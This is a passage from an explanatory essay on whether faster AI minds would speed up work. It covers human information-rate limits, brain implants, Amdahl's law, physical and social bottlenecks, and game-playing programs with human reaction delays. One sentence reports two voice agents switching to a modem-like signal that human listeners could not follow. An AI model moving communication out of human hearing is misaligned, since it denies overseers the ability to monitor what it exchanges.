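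Faster hands could still help even when the rates match. Cherry studied the cube first and turned it afterwards. If a machine had made his memorised turns instantly, his time would have fallen from 12.78 seconds to 5.5, making him 2.3 times as fast. A typist would gain less because reading and typing overlap, so faster fingers help only until reading or comprehension becomes the slowest stage.

The output channel also clearly affects the speed of language. At 1 bit a character, the average person types English at about 4 bits a second, speaks it at 13 and reads it at 20. The same mind does all three, so the average typist's fingers, or lack of practice with them, must account for some of the difference. Zheng and Meister are trying to explain a 100-million-fold gap, so the factor of three between typing and speech matters little to them, but it could cut a day's writing to a few hours.

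### One decision at a time

The senses handle many things at once. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, which analyse different small patches of the scene in parallel. Deciding seems to proceed one thing at a time. At a party, people can follow one conversation through the noise but not three. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap between the senses and behaviour to this change from parallel to serial processing.

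Proponents' main laboratory evidence is the psychological refractory period, a delay in responding to the second of two signals that arrive close together. In a 1989 experiment by the American psychologists Harold Pashler and James Johnston, people heard a high or low tone and pressed a key with one hand to report which it was. A fraction of a second after the tone, a letter appeared, and they identified it by pressing a key with the other hand. The shorter the gap between tone and letter, the longer people took to respond to the letter. The signals went to different senses and the responses used different hands, so competition for the same sense organ or fingers cannot explain the delay.

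The usual explanation is that people can sense two things at once and move both hands at once, but can make only one choice at a time. On this account, the response time for the letter is

RT₂ = max(S₁ + D₁ − g, S₂) + D₂ + A₂

where S, D and A are the times for sensing, deciding and acting, the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the tone and the letter, and g is the gap between them. Suppose that for each signal sensing takes 100 milliseconds, deciding 150 and acting 100. Alone, either response takes 350 milliseconds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person recognises it 100 milliseconds later but is busy with the tone for another 100. The response to the letter then takes 450 milliseconds.

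Pashler and Johnston tested this by making some letters faint, and so slower to recognise. Suppose a faint letter takes an extra 60 milliseconds. If it appears 400 milliseconds after the tone, the person has finished with the tone and the response is 60 milliseconds slower. If it appears after only 50 milliseconds, the person recognises it during the wait that would have happened anyway, and the response still takes 450 milliseconds. In the experiment, faintness did slow people much less when the letter came soon after the tone, which is hard to explain unless the queue forms after recognition.

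The limit may not be completely fixed. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that some people lost nearly all the delay after several sessions of practice with two easy tasks, one answered aloud and the other by hand. A queue explains only why people make one choice at a time, not why each choice carries so few bits. *Artificial Stupidity* lists the refractory period as one of three separate bottlenecks in human processing, along with limits on what people can consciously notice and how much they can hold in visual memory. The 10 bits a second could come from several limits acting together.

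Nobody knows what in the brain causes the queue. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for limited neural resources, but Zheng and Meister find no convincing account of what those resources are. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and a fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and decide, has about 5,000 times as many neurons as a fly.

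They offer two guesses. Early brains may have evolved to steer a body towards food, and a body can go in only one direction at a time. Or the neurons may be needed to switch rapidly between small jobs, such as the 45 or so steps in making a cup of tea. Neither guess suggests that thinking has to be this slow.

### Elon Musk and the direct link to the brain

Zheng and Meister predict that, with a brain implant, the entrepreneur Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which develops such implants, partly to connect people more closely with AI. He believes that the body holds the mind back. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in a 2018 interview. "It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand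 things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once, but can only do them one by one.

Musk is partly right that fingers limit output, since the average person would roughly triple theirs by talking instead of typing. But dictation software can provide that gain without surgery. To improve on speech, an implant would have to send out thoughts faster than people can put them into words.

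Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why more electrodes might not be enough. An implant records electrical signals and software recognises patterns in them, but the person still has to choose and confirm what counts as a message. Someone's brain may activate a word because they want to say it, or because they are reading it, imagining it or trying not to say it. The software can guess which, and good guesses would leave the person fewer choices to make. Jiang therefore expects gains at first, then diminishing returns as confirming the message becomes the slow part.

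Jiang also identifies a gap in the evidence for Zheng and Meister's prediction. Every measurement so far comes from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in the data. The memory contests partly fill this gap, because the competitors hardly had to move while memorising and still managed only 5 to 18 bits a second. But memorising random digits is an odd task and may be a poor measure of how quickly someone can form an idea.

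Existing brain implants do not settle whether thought is the limit. Zheng and Meister cite one from 2021 that decoded a paralysed person's attempted handwriting at 90 characters a minute, which is 18 words per minute or 1.5 bits a second. A 2023 implant decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, and another team reported 78 in the same year. Both speech systems were faster than the average able-bodied typist but much slower than ordinary talk. The 62-word system also got about one word in four wrong when it used a large vocabulary. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second in cursor control, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse.

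None of these results, which date from 2021 to 2024, beats an able-bodied person who can talk or use a mouse. They are also a poor test of the prediction, because the patients could not speak or move normally and the implants recorded only a small, noisy sample of their brain activity. The equipment may well have limited their speed. A proper test would give an implant to someone with a healthy voice and measure whether they could communicate faster than they can talk. If they could sustain several hundred words a minute of new and accurate text, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit.

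### What the 10 bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". He and the neuroscientist Andrew Pruszynski have since published a Comment making this case. As Xie and Alanwar summarise their argument, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

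Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from images. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes limited the angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning this perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. That may be a fair answer to the idea that people unconsciously store everything they see, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about balance. His objection matters for physical skills, because a robot walking over rough ground or catching a ball would be competing with a human control system that handles far more than 10 bits a second. It makes little difference to reading a contract or answering email, where the outcome depends on deliberate choices.

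Paradromics, which makes high-capacity brain implants, has also criticised the article. It has a commercial interest in the answer, since few people would pay for such an implant if a telephone line were enough. Yet in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the company, Matt Angle accepts that people perform tasks at only 10 to 50 bits a second. He calculates that a 1959 telephone modem, running at 100 bits a second, could transmit everything a person wants to do, and even suggests that thinking, rather than the body, may be the best candidate for replacement. These concessions run against the company's interest, which makes them more persuasive than its criticism.

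Angle's main objection is that reading a simple message may require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Jiang makes the same point. It is a good engineering reason to build implants with many electrodes, but it does not imply that their users would think or work any faster.

He also argues that people care about more than finishing tasks. In his example, a fairground player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. Someone could play by listening to a description of the picture and telling a robot arm "left" or "right", but the game would no longer be fun. Likewise, a blind person who wants to see their children's faces won't be satisfied with a spoken description. Zheng and Meister's suggestion that language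 could replace most implants doesn't account for this, but the objection doesn't affect their estimate of how fast people get things done.

Angle also gives the company's own estimate of how much information the body's movements could carry. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits a second. He uses this to show that the body can do far more than the mind uses. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* uses the same figure as evidence against the 10-bit estimate, because a brain limited to 10 bits a second supposedly could not manage everyday movement. But the 10-bit estimate counts only the choices that affect the outcome of a task, not the details of movement, and most joint positions follow from a single choice such as "walk to the door". The 465-bit figure is also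 too high for most real movement because it treats the joints as independent, while a walking person's hips, knees and ankles move together in a repeating pattern.

### What follows for software

A software mind that had to make all its choices one at a time, at human speed, would gain little from not having a body. But the limit applies only to information that has to pass through the mind. Retyping the 300-word email would mean handling about 1,500 bits, which takes 150 seconds at 10 bits a second. A program can copy the same text between files without anyone reading it, so the mind only has to decide which file to copy. The human-speed copy would therefore still save a lot of time on moving data and filling in forms, even if Zheng and Meister are entirely right. An ordinary office worker can copy and paste too, so the advantage is greatest where a person currently has to read from one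 program and type into another.

A machine need not have this limit. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talking in English discovered that they were both AIs and switched to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. They argue that the pace of language suits human listeners and that two programs have no reason to keep to it. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second by the method Zheng and Meister use for typing, and one that writes 1,500 produces about 5,600. A single model also works in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can work much faster than a person, and a thousand copies can each read a different document at the same time.

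Those figures count all output text, right or wrong. Zheng and Meister's typist reaches 10 bits a second only by copying accurately, and by the same standard a model that writes 5,600 bits a second of plausible but wrong answers conveys very little. Faster computing raises the useful rate only if the answers are good, yet Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years.

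## The case that the physical world and other people set the pace

A mind that could think and type instantly would still have to wait for replies to its emails. In the earlier example, the reply arrived an hour after 231 seconds of work, so software that did the work instantly would make the whole task only 1.06 times as fast. On the third view, most important work is like this. Most of the time it takes to develop a drug, build a bridge or decide a court case is spent waiting for things that neither a faster mind nor a faster connection can speed up.

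### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law puts a number on this. Call the total time for a task T, and suppose that an improvement makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so

new time = (1 − f) × T + f × T / s

speedup = T / new time = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Sotala's formula for sharing a task among n processors is the same, with n in place of s. Direct access to data shortens sensing and acting, and a faster mind shortens deciding as well. Neither shortens waiting, which is always part of the remaining fraction, 1 − f.

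| What changes | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time disappears | 1 / 0.7 | 1.43 |
| 80% of the time disappears | 1 / 0.2 | 5 |
| 80% of the task becomes ten times faster | 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) | 3.6 |

Making that 80% a hundred times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 4.8, and making it ten million times faster, as in Critch's argument, raises that only to 5.0. If a fifth of a task is waiting, a hundredfold speedup of the rest gives almost all the possible benefit.

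The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made a narrower argument, without equations, against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed went on moving and organising data, and this work seemed to require doing things in order. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that many processors could run at most five to seven times as fast as one, and that effort spent on them was wasted unless single processors sped up by nearly as much. Someone who expects a lot from fast minds could cite this too, because a single faster thinker speeds up the step-by-step work that many slower ones cannot share.

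*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in chip design, considers a job in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. A tool that writes the design 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool makes it 1.25 times as fast. The paper assumes the 20% figure rather than measuring it. It also points out that when steps overlap, elapsed time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If a ten-day safety test runs while someone spends three days writing the manual, writing the manual instantly saves no time. The formula therefore gives the most time that an improvement can save.

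### Bodies and distances

Nikita Sokolsky objected to Critch's argument, saying that a mind ten million times faster would not be ten million times more capable, since it may have to act through physical processes that are no faster for it than for people. Critics of Critch's argument gave the example of a military drone that needs a human operator's confirmation before it fires. Replacing the operator with an AI would remove that delay, but the drone would still need time to fly, turn, aim and refuel.

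Running machinery faster takes much more energy, because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed. If a robot arm moves a 10-kilogram box one metre in one second, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second, the box reaches 2 metres a second and carries 20 joules. To do the same in a tenth of a second, the arm has to get the box to 20 metres a second, which takes 2,000 joules. It also has to push with about 40 times the force of gravity on the box, which few boxes or their contents would survive.

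Limbs obey the same rule. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, calculated how long an animal needs to swing a leg to a new position once its muscles have begun to pull. In their simplest model this inertial delay is

t = 2 × √(I × Δθ / τ)

where I is the leg's resistance to being turned, Δθ is the angle it has to cover and τ is the turning force of the muscles. Doubling the force shortens the delay by only about 30%, and a leg that moves ten times faster needs a hundred times the force.

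Nerve delays, though, can limit an animal's movements before muscle strength does. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) used computer models of mammals recovering from a trip or a push. Responses guided by continuous feedback used only a fraction of the available force, because nerve signals arrived so late that stronger corrections would have made the animal unstable. For a one-kilogram animal repositioning its leg, the feedback response took about 199 milliseconds and a movement planned in advance took 62. About half of the 62 was the delay before the muscles pulled, so without it the animal could perhaps finish in 31 milliseconds, a sixth of the feedback response's time. Faster signals and better control would help a robot of that size a great deal before its motors became the limit.

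That limit depends on body size. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that small movable parts of the human body swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and that human reaction times are on the same scale. Reacting much faster would occasionally help, but not enough to be worth it. A shorter limb swings faster, so an "em", his word for a whole brain emulation, would want a faster brain if it had a small body. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world where ems do most of the work, Hanson concludes that the natural body for a mind running a thousand times faster than a person is about a millimetre tall.

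The leg model gives roughly the same result. If muscle force grows with the muscle's cross-section, the inertial delay shrinks in proportion to height, so a body a thousand times shorter can complete its movements a thousand times faster. Falling does not speed up by the same factor. An object takes 14 milliseconds to fall one millimetre, which the tiny worker would experience as 14 seconds. Shrinking the body might suit work on very small components, but a millimetre-tall worker cannot carry bricks, and most objects that people want moved are sized for human bodies.

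Distance is harder to overcome. Hanson calculates that minds running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to them. An hour's drive across a city would feel like almost six weeks, so he expects them to make things locally and largely give up on space travel.

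He also thinks faster minds alone should not increase economic growth much. The economy in his book doubles every few weeks, but mainly because its factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines.

### Experiments

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to science in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and he suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

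- the speed of the outside world;
- missing data;
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- human laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Most of these limits apply to biology. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years. Suppose a biologist needs five rounds of an experiment, each with 14 days of growing cells and 2 days of analysis and planning. The project takes 80 days. If the analysis and planning took no time, it would still take 70 days, which is 1.14 times as fast. Training an AI model is similar. The computation can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and thinking faster while it runs doesn't get researchers the result any sooner.

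Amodei still guesses that millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is open to more than this roughly tenfold acceleration, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic.

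His main evidence for the tenfold figure is that many important discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see its use. If that is typical, a lack of ideas has slowed biology more than the time cells take to grow. But he relies on a handful of famous cases and calls his numbers guesses. He also assumes the AI is smarter as well as faster, so his numbers are a rough upper limit on what speed alone could do.

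### Other people

A person who talks at 140 words per minute talks no faster to a computer. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, a half-hour meeting would last 50 hours. Hanson expects ems who often talk to ordinary people to run at close to human speed, since they would gain little by paying to run faster.

Signatures are worse, because the document spends most of the time waiting in someone's inbox. If a contract takes two hours to draft and then needs three signatures in turn, each after a two-day wait, the whole process takes 146 hours, and drafting it instantly saves 1.4% of that. Some waits are deliberate, such as the notice period before an eviction or the follow-up in a drug trial, and a faster lawyer or doctor has no right to shorten them.

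*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who delegate to AI agents. In its model, agents can split up the routine parts of a task, but a person has to think through the new parts. If a fifth of the task is new, agents can make it at most five times faster, however many there are. This limit follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper's simulations only confirm the arithmetic. The most doubtful assumption is that novelty will always need a person.

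In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) sees the same pattern in the history of computing. He notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix, a standard operation on a grid of numbers, very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

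### Ways around the waiting

One reply is to work on many cases at once. John Gustafson made the classic version while working with a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Only 0.4 to 0.8% of the work in his programs had to happen in order, but even that should have limited the speedup to between about 110 and 200 by Amdahl's formula. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. He got them by giving the machine bigger problems. People with a faster computer rarely run the old problem in less time, he argued. They run a more detailed one in the same time, and most of the extra work is the kind that processors can share. If s′ is the share of the running time that stays serial, then N processors do

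s′ + (1 − s′) × N

times as much work as one processor could in the same period. With a fifth of the time serial and 100 processors, that is about 80 times the work. A fixed task that is a fifth serial would finish only 4.8 times as fast.

One of the two laws is about throughput and the other is about latency. Suppose an insurance clerk spends an hour on each claim and waits 23 hours for the customer's documents. She works on other claims while she waits, so she gets through eight in a working day. A program that needed only half an hour per claim would get through 16 in the same time, but each customer would still hear back after 23.5 hours instead of 24. Waiting barely limits how many claims get done, but it does limit how soon any one of them is finished, which matters more if there is only one claim, or if the task is to find a cure for a particular patient.

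Parallel work also fails when each step needs the result of the last. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI agent teams of different sizes received jobs divided up in advance. Jobs made of independent pieces sped up most as the teams grew, and strictly sequential jobs gained almost nothing. Agents that have to negotiate who does what lose more time, so the test favoured the teams. A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so 5 members make 10 pairs and 10 members make 45.

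With enough money, a researcher can sometimes run experiments at the same time instead of in sequence. If each of the biologist's five rounds has three possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, she could run every possible experiment at the start. That takes 121 experiments instead of 5, but finishes in about 16 days instead of 80. It works only if she can list the possible results in advance, and unexpected results are often the valuable ones.

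Another reply is to choose tasks that are entirely digital, such as proving a theorem, sorting an archive or writing a program that comes with its own tests. These tasks don't have to wait for cells to grow or people to sign anything, so almost all of the work can speed up. Some waiting remains, since tests take time to run and Amodei counts existing software among the things that move slowly. The larger difficulty is that, although a proof may be complete in itself, a new scheduling program doesn't help a hospital until the staff use it.

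Jones calls steps like that weak links, because the weakest one limits the output of the whole chain. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. If everything else stays the same, an infinite amount of software would make the economy only about 2% bigger, which is also what Amdahl's formula gives (1 / 0.98). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, explains that this is why economists and AI researchers can expect very different things from the same technology. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build an economic model around weak links, and even in its fastest scenario growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30% by then, because automation would reach the slow links sooner than the model allows. Amdahl's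 formula can't settle this disagreement, because it takes as given the share of work that stays slow, and that share is what they disagree about.

Simulating a process replaces waiting with computing, which faster hardware can speed up. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is Amodei's best example of a computer succeeding where decades of physical modelling had struggled. He hopes better models of cells and animals will reduce the number of rounds a drug trial needs.

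Simulation works best where people already know the rules and have data to check them against. It does badly in chaotic systems, where small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Someone also still has to test a new drug on people at least once to find out whether the simulation was wrong. A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. That is fair, but finding a way around them may itself take experiments.

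The last reply is to remove people from the process. This works where a person only passes information along, such as a clerk who copies orders between systems or approves requests without reading them. Where many people would do equally well, a program can instead shorten the wait by contacting them all at once, for example by phoning a thousand suppliers and taking the first who agrees. Neither method helps when the task needs a particular person's consent, such as a patient's, or a decision that the law reserves for a judge.

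Removing a check can also lose time if the check would have caught a mistake. If an approval takes a day and a missed mistake takes a month to fix, skipping the approval saves time on average only if fewer than one case in 30 contains such a mistake. Some of Critch's defenders see the human delay as a danger because whoever stops waiting for people gains an edge over rivals who still wait, so competition could push people out of decisions where the delay did some good.

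Long waits also matter less when people are competing to be first. Selling a flat may take three months, so software that submits a buyer's offer three minutes sooner barely shortens the process. But if the seller accepts the first good offer, those three minutes decide who gets the flat.

Weak links also don't slow everything down equally. In the working-paper version of his article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, since breaking one link can damage the whole chain. A new medicine has to get through every slow stage, from growing the cells to winning regulatory approval, but someone attacking the company that makes it might only need to break into its computers.

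## Game-playing programs with and without human reaction delays

Video games avoid most of the waiting that holds up a drug trial or a contract. The game keeps moving while players decide, so a slow decision puts them at an immediate disadvantage. Researchers can also change a program's reaction time without changing anything else about it, which they can't do with a person. Games therefore come closer than most tasks to letting researchers vary latency while holding skill fixed.

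The experiments below date from 2017 to 2019, and the programs in them are now out of date. Each program learned a single game by reinforcement learning, in which it plays a huge number of matches and adjusts itself to repeat whatever led to points or wins. These programs could react so quickly that their designers had to slow them down for a fair match, whereas language models that play games tend to react too slowly.

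### How to slow a program down

A game redraws the screen a fixed number of times a second, and each picture is called a frame. At 60 frames a second, a frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so 12 frames last 200 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to react to a light. Fifteen frames last 250 milliseconds.

An imposed delay is a wait that a designer adds so that the program reacts no faster than a person. The simplest way to add one is a queue. When the program chooses an action, the action joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out whichever action is at the front. If the queue always holds six actions, each one takes effect six steps after the program chose it. Many programs also act only once every few frames, which adds a little more. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, give the average reaction time in frames as

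d × f + (f − 1)/2

where d is the length of the queue and f is the number of frames from one action to the next. The second term allows for events that happen just after the program has looked, which go unnoticed until it looks again. With a queue of six and an action every second frame, the total is 12.5 frames, or 208 milliseconds.

The queue adds latency without reducing throughput or accuracy. A program that acts every second frame makes 1,800 choices a minute with or without a queue, while top professionals at the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. A program with a human reaction time may still have inhuman hands, so three quantities need separate measurements:

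- the loss when someone delays a program that has already learned to play without a delay;
- the loss that remains after the program has learned again with the delay in place;
- the gain from acting more often, or more accurately, than a person can.

Adding a delay to a program that was trained without one can make speed look more valuable than it is. For example, a program that has learned to dodge every blow at the last moment will keep trying to do so after the delay is added, and every blow will land. If it had trained with the delay, it could have learned to stand further back.

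### Learning with a delay

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game in which two players try to knock each other off a stage. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program that read both characters' positions, speeds and current moves from the game's memory, so it didn't have to interpret images. After the program had played against copies of itself for two weeks, they took it to two tournaments. It came out ahead of all ten professionals listed in their results, who ranked between 16th and 70th, with a total of 65 knockouts to their 36.

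The program reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. Everyone played as Captain Falcon, a character whose attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become dangerous. A person who needs 200 milliseconds to notice such an attack has 50 left to escape, while the program had 217. But the researchers thought Captain Falcon was perhaps the worst of the popular characters for taking advantage of quick reactions, because his attacks are too slow to punish a brief opening.

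The program's fast reactions did not make up for gaps in what it had learned. One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage made the program stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side.

The main criticism of the program was its unrealistic reaction speed, so the researchers also trained versions with a delay. Each received the last several frames and the actions it had chosen during them. The versions with a delay of 2 or 4 frames still played fairly well, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10 frames (100 to 167 milliseconds), which is still quicker than a normal human reaction.

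Firoiu and colleagues suspected that the handicap explained only part of the drop. Reinforcement learning depends on connecting a reward with the actions that produced it, and a delay puts more time between them. If they were right, the delayed programs were less skilled as well as slower, so the drop overstates how much quick reactions help a player who already knows how to play.

The 2018 paper also reported results for six Atari games with delays from zero to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays led to significantly lower scores on five of them and mixed results on Ms. Pac-Man. Against Melee's built-in opponent, delays of 50 to 250 milliseconds slowed learning and lowered the final score.

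A delay makes the game harder partly because the program must choose each action before it sees the situation in which the action will take effect. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 conditions, such as running, rolling, stunned or halfway through an attack, and the right move depends on which. The program also has to take account of the actions already in the queue. With 54 possible actions and a queue of six, each situation in the game can occur with 54⁶, or about 25 billion, different queues. A neural network doesn't need to learn each combination separately, but it still has far more cases to handle than a program that acts at once.

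### Predicting the present

People have the same difficulty and deal with it by predicting what will happen. A tennis player begins the swing well before the ball reaches the racket. Vision also seems to include some prediction. In the flash-lag effect, an optical illusion, people see a moving object further along its path than it is.

Firoiu and colleagues gave their delayed programs a comparable ability. They trained a second network, P, which takes a state of the game and an action and estimates the next state. At each moment the program has the latest state, s₀, and a list of the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that are waiting in its queue. It then calculates

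s₁ = P(s₀, a₀), s₂ = P(s₁, a₁), s₃ = P(s₂, a₂)

and continues until it has used up the queue. The last state is its estimate of the situation in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses the action to suit that. If the character has just jumped and the queue holds six instructions to drift left, the estimate will show it lower down and further left, perhaps about to land, and the program can prepare a move for the landing. During training, the researchers compared each estimate with what really happened and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

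Prediction can replace reaction because a player needs to react only to what it could not foresee. Over 200 milliseconds, a falling character or a flying ball is almost entirely predictable, and an opponent's decisions are not. Suppose an opponent changes plan at random, once every two seconds on average. The chance of a change during a delay of t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/2)

which is 9.5% for 200 milliseconds and 1.6% for 33. A program that predicted everything else perfectly would act on the right picture about 90% of the time at human speed, against 98% at 33 milliseconds. Without prediction, it would act on an out-of-date picture whenever anything was moving.

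A skilled opponent is harder to play against than a random one because good players try to change plans when it is too late to respond. The model in the experiment did not infer the opponent's plans and treated the other player as part of the environment.

To test the model, the researchers trained three programs that acted every third frame with a queue of four actions, a delay of 12 frames. One predicted all four steps, one predicted two, and one predicted none. Against the built-in opponent, the programs with prediction did slightly worse than the one without, since that opponent is easy to exploit and the extra network slowed training. When the three played each other, the program that predicted all four steps won by a wide margin.

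They then recorded matches against a human player known as Professor Pro, who was the best in the UK and 41st in the world:

| Program | Delay before frame skipping | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction | 12 frames (200 ms) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Prediction, trained further | 14 frames (233 ms) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The table fits the idea that prediction helps, but it covers few games. If the two 12-frame programs had been equally good, the one with prediction would still have taken all three wins about 15% of the time. The contests between programs are better evidence.

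The 2018 paper describes the result as close to even, but the record was 5 wins and 10 losses. The 2017 program, reacting in 33 milliseconds, had beaten players ranked above and below 41st. The two programs differed in training as well as in delay, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of speed, but it suggests that quick reactions accounted for a good part of the earlier wins. The game's closest example of speed replacing skill is probably a Melee program with handwritten rules, which the 2018 paper also mentions. It played almost perfectly against people in a limited setting where its reactions were unrestricted.

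With a delay of 300 milliseconds, produced by a queue of nine actions and one action every second frame, the program had to run its prediction model nine times for every choice and could no longer keep up with the live game. Errors also build up when each prediction starts from the one before it.

### Programs that won at human speed

Other researchers found that a delay weakened their programs much less. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to play a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In this version, two teams try to carry off each other's flags, and players can tag opponents with a gadget that sends them back to their base. The programs saw only the screen, at a lower resolution than people did.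 In a tournament with 40 human players, they won more often than strong human players.

The programs were also quicker to attempt a tag, taking 258 milliseconds on average after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for people. These times may include turning to face the opponent as well as reacting. Strong human players were not measurably faster than average ones, so quickness does not seem to explain differences in skill among the people who took part.

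To find out how much the programs depended on speed, the researchers interfered with their ability to fire, without retraining them, and had them play against scripted opponents. The programs won as often as before at average response times of up to 375 milliseconds, and their win rate dropped to 85% at 448. This was a mild test of sudden delay. Only tagging was slower, and the programs could still steer and navigate as quickly as before. The opponents came from the middle of five difficulty levels, so the programs may have been skilled enough to win despite the delay. And 448 milliseconds is still faster than the 627 that people needed for a successful tag.

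*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which programs trained while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late. The programs act 15 times a second, so they lagged by four steps. Strong human players won 21% of games against them, and intermediate players won 12%. Two professional games testers had won 25% of their games against the original programs on randomly generated maps, after long practice, and testers won 30% against the delayed ones. If the conditions were otherwise the same, training with a human delay raised the testers' win rate by about five percentage points. The delayed programs tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

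OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its program for playing Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, explained the original figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2 heroes* (2018). Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a frame lasts 33 milliseconds. The program observed every fourth frame, so it detected an event 1.5 frames late on average and could respond one frame after that. The total delay was 2.5 frames, or about 82.5 milliseconds.

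In July 2018 OpenAI announced that it had increased its program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It had seen no evidence that this changed how the program played, and it credited the program's strength to teamwork and coordination rather than reflexes. That August the program won two games out of three against a team whose players OpenAI (2018) ranked in the top 0.05%. Later that month it lost to two stronger professional teams. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* (2018), one of them won with "various high-level strategic pushes". In April 2019 an improved version defeated the reigning world champions.

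This is weaker evidence than the Capture the Flag result. OpenAI's announcement gives no win rates for the program at 80 and at 200 milliseconds. The company also made several other changes in the same weeks, including adding new parts of the game and letting the program play with 18 characters instead of five. Progress from more training could have hidden any loss from the longer delay.

The final version of OpenAI's Dota 2 program reacted after 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this delay came partly from an effort to save computing power. If the game had to wait for the program to respond to each observation, the game and the network would each sit idle while the other ran. OpenAI therefore ran them at the same time, so each action was based on the previous observation. This increased latency but also raised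 training throughput, and the program still beat the best human team.

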